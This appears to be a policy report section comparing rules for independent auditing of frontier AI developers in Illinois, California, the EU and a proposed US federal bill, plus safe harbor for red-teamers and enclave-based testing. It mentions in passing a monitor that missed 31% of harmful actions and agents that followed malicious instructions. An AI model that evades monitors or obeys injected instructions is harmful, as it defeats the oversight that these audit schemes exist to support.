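Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require large developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

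The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Each must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the framework and the law's other safety requirements.

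This would fill a gap in OpenAI's November agreements, none of which covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. But developers write their own frameworks, and although the law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, it lets the developer decide how demanding to be on each. If a framework promised a two-day test for cyberattack skills before each release, an auditor could confirm that the developer always ran the test, even if two days were far too short to find anything.

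The developer still chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. The law requires the developer to have an auditor, but the developer can hire a different one the next year. In the earlier example of repeat engagements, an evaluator that wrote one harsh report lost about 2.2 engagements in expected future work, which would be worth $2.2 million if a yearly audit were worth $1 million.

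The law also forbids an audit if either party has "a financial interest in the other party", but it doesn't define "financial interest". If the term covers only investments, Anthropic couldn't hire Goodfire, in which it has invested, but could hire Accenture. If the term also covers shared business ventures, Accenture would probably be excluded too. A court or the state's attorney general may have to decide which reading applies.

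Auditors will have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including the full versions of documents that the developer publishes with redactions. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Those restrictions could protect trade secrets, but they would make some audits very slow. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, relied on an AI model to read the transcripts, which would be difficult for an auditor who couldn't copy anything. The law doesn't mention interviews with staff or a right to run the model. An auditor who wanted either would have to argue that it counted as necessary material.

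Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. In the earlier example of the monitor that missed 31% of harmful actions, the developer might remove the figure, but readers would probably learn that something about the monitor had been redacted.

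The law guarantees state officials only the redacted version. It exempts any unredacted report they hold from public-records requests, but doesn't require the developer to give them one. An official who suspected that a redaction hid an embarrassing finding might therefore have no easy way to check.

### California's two laws on evaluators

California has regulated the evaluators without requiring frontier developers to use them. Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". A press release from the office of state Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

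A developer might still want an assessment because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This gives developers a reason to pay for audits, but also to prefer auditors who are likely to assess them favourably.

Designated organisations may charge the companies they assess a reasonable market rate, but may not accept payment that depends on the results. These terms are close to Apollo Research's own rules. The organisations must also report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence. Legislators will learn more about evaluators' finances than they do now, but the law gives them no right to see an evaluator's findings on a particular model.

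The second law, AB 1405, is stricter about personal ties. From 2029, nobody may sell an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law without first registering with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the rules for registered auditors:

- An auditor can't examine work that it designed, developed or operated for the client.
- It can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
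- The people doing the audit can't seek or negotiate a job with the client while it is under way.

Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI to correct bad behaviour in its models, probably could not carry out a covered audit of that work. An earlier version of the bill would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before accepting a job with the client. The enacted version has no such waiting period, so the hope of being hired could still influence an auditor's report.

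Registered auditors must describe any material gaps in the access they received, but they deliver their report to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to publish it. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit doesn't count as a conflict of interest by itself.

### The European Union's code and the Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act lets a public authority choose the evaluator. Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate serious risks, or to check compliance if the developer's documents aren't enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to start imposing such fines in August 2026.

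An expert whom the Commission appoints doesn't need the developer's goodwill to get the next assignment. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission's right is therefore weakest for unreleased models, where outside evaluators depend most on developers. Lawyers could also dispute whether the right covers models that a developer uses only internally. The Commission must protect trade secrets and has no general duty to publish what its experts find.

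The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories to the safety and security chapter promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that could pose the most serious risks. A signatory can skip this if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after searching early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer selects the evaluator, and the code sets no rule about who pays.

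After releasing a model, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chains of thought if available, and a version with few safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators, but they still decide who meets them.

The code's rules on publication are better for these evaluators than OpenAI's 2025 contract terms, which required OpenAI's approval and set no deadline for it. A signatory can't normally delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, and promises not to take legal or technical action against them for publishing. Evaluators have to meet conditions in return, such as not misusing people's private data. The promise would be hard to enforce against quieter retaliation, such as rejecting a critic's next application, because the developer could say that another candidate had met its criteria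 better.

### The proposed federal law

The FRONTIER Act would go further than Illinois, especially for the largest companies. Representatives from both parties introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. An earlier draft adopted Illinois's idea of mandatory audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to get a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework. The rules on hiring and paying the auditor are almost the same as in Illinois, but the bill would also give the auditor a right of access to the developer's personnel and systems. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

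Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is difficult to judge because it means comparing, say, faster medical research with a small chance of mass deaths. The assessments would also cover models that a developer used only internally.

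At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for a developer to delay bad news, though the bill doesn't stop a verifier from showing the developer a draft first. Officials could read the unredacted report and review any redaction that seemed too broad. The public version would have to describe what the developer had removed and why. The verifier would also have to report any material limits on its access.

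A developer that refused access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the penalty alone might not persuade it to reveal something very damaging. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply.

The developer would still choose its verifier from those licensed. The bill doesn't specify who pays, so developers presumably would unless the regulations required otherwise. Licence applicants would have to report their funding sources and show that they were independent of the AI industry. Officials could decide that a verifier was too dependent on one client's fees, but the bill sets no limit on that dependence.

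A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Suppose a verifier that lost its licence would lose 20 engagements with various developers, and a lenient report carries a 10% chance of this. A lenient report would then lose it two engagements on average, almost as many as the 2.2 lost through a harsh report in the earlier example. These numbers are invented, and the threat would be much weaker if officials rarely discovered bad assessments.

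Under the bill, the government could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. These checks resemble the repeat readings in the Gujarat experiment, although the bill doesn't make them random or routine. If the developer chose the second verifier too, it could pick another lenient one.

The bill would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This protection might persuade more organisations to apply for licences, since even a careful evaluator could go bankrupt defending itself after a disaster. But it would also free verifiers from one of the restraints that credit-rating agencies face.

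If passed, the bill could override part of Illinois's law. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning third-party audits. The bill doesn't define "new", so courts might have to decide whether the word covers a state law enacted before the bill. California's laws would be more likely to survive, because SB 813 places no obligations on developers and AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors.

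The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report each year on how independent the verifiers were and what threatened their independence. Its findings could eventually provide some of the evidence on payment and repeat business that researchers now lack, particularly if the office could compare verifiers' reports with the contracts they later won or lost.

### Government institutes without a right of entry

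The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, are publicly funded but can test unreleased models only if developers agree, as Anthropic's refusal over Claude Mythos 5.1 showed. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

Voluntary access also affects what the institutes publish. In May 2024, the British institute released test results for five models identified only by colour names, so readers couldn't tell which developer had made which model. That November, the two institutes published a joint report on a named model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested the model before its release but published the report about four weeks afterwards. The institutes have published few details of their agreements, so it is hard to know whether a developer can insist on removing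 a passage.

The American institute was much blunter in September 2025 about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American models it tested. The institute could download DeepSeek's models, so it had no access to lose. But criticising a Chinese company also suited the US government politically, so the report isn't good evidence of how the institute would treat an American developer whose next model it hoped to get access to.

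Evaluators with a legal right to test models before release would not need an invitation from the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would do the testing, while officials would receive their reports and could order more assessments. A government that wanted its own institute to check the verifiers' work would have to give the institute similar access to the models.

### Protection for researchers who don't ask permission

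Researchers can test a released model without an invitation, but trying to get around its safeguards may break the developer's terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the threat of losing their accounts or being sued discouraged researchers from doing this work. They proposed that developers commit not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find.

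American law only partly protects outside evaluators. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover a study of whether a model deceives people, which isn't clearly security research. A statute could protect researchers more reliably than a company's promise or a department's policy.

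Legal protection would also make it easier to compare invited evaluators' reports with what uninvited researchers find after release, which would help detect lenient evaluations.

Legal protection can't replace access before release. It lets researchers use a model they can already reach, but no customer account can reach a model that exists only on the developer's internal systems. Breaking into those systems to test it would be the sort of intrusion that hacking laws are meant to prevent. There is a partial exception when unreleased agents leave public traces, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki. A law could protect researchers who study those traces, without giving them the internal records needed to explain what they find.

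### The double-blind test of a Google model

One common objection to giving evaluators access is that developers fear losing trade secrets. AVERI's sealed test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026 offers an answer. The test ran in an enclave, a part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

AVERI used unpublished questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests by the industry consortium MLCommons. PySyft software managed each party's confidential code and data and the approvals needed to run them, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Before the test, the hardware proved which code it was running, so the parties could check that they had approved it. The encrypted questions and the model's encrypted weights then entered the enclave. MINT Research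 reports that only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its run.

Google DeepMind (2026) presented the method mainly as a way to stop test questions from leaking into later models' training. With an enclave, Epoch AI could test closed models repeatedly on FrontierMath's held-out problems without showing the developer the problems.

The enclaves still ran on Google's cloud, and Google had to agree to the test and to the choice of model, a small one that customers could already use. Since AVERI couldn't see the weights, it needed some other assurance that they belonged to the model customers were getting. An evaluator can check this by asking both the sealed model and the public one a separate set of harmless questions and comparing the answers.

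None of the parties appears to have published the model's score, so the public learned that the method could work but not how safe the model was. Encryption can keep a developer from reading an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator's right to publish the answers still depends on a contract or a law. The method also suits fixed sets of questions better than investigations such as Apollo's, which involve reading internal records and talking to staff.

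### AEF-1 and the remaining gaps

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few that are widely accepted. AEF-1 could help fill this gap. If a regulator made AEF-1's usual minimum of 20 working days compulsory, a developer could no longer offer an evaluator four days and call the result an independent audit. Until a law or contract includes the standard, a developer can refuse to meet it, and the evaluator must either decline the work or accept worse terms.

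The table below estimates how much each remedy would reduce each form of dependence if it worked as intended. "Disclosed" means the dependence would remain but readers would know about it. The American laws and the FRONTIER Act don't entitle evaluators to free computing, so even an auditor with a legal right to see a model might need the developer's credits to test it thoroughly. Several of the remedies would work better together; a lottery, for example, would do more good if the winner also had a legal right to enter and to publish.

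| Remedy | Payment | API credits | Access | Control over publication | Personal and career ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees that don't depend on results | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Refusing developers' fees and relying on donors | Mostly | No | No | No | No |
| Publishing contracts and conflicts of interest | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Pooled funding | Mostly | Partly | No | No | No |
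| Random or other outside selection | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Compulsory rotation | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Editorial rights in contracts | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Government institutes | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Disclosed |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
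| European Commission's own evaluations | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Partly | No | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Legal protection for uninvited researchers | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Double-blind testing | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Minimum testing time, as in AEF-1 | No | No | Partly | No | No |
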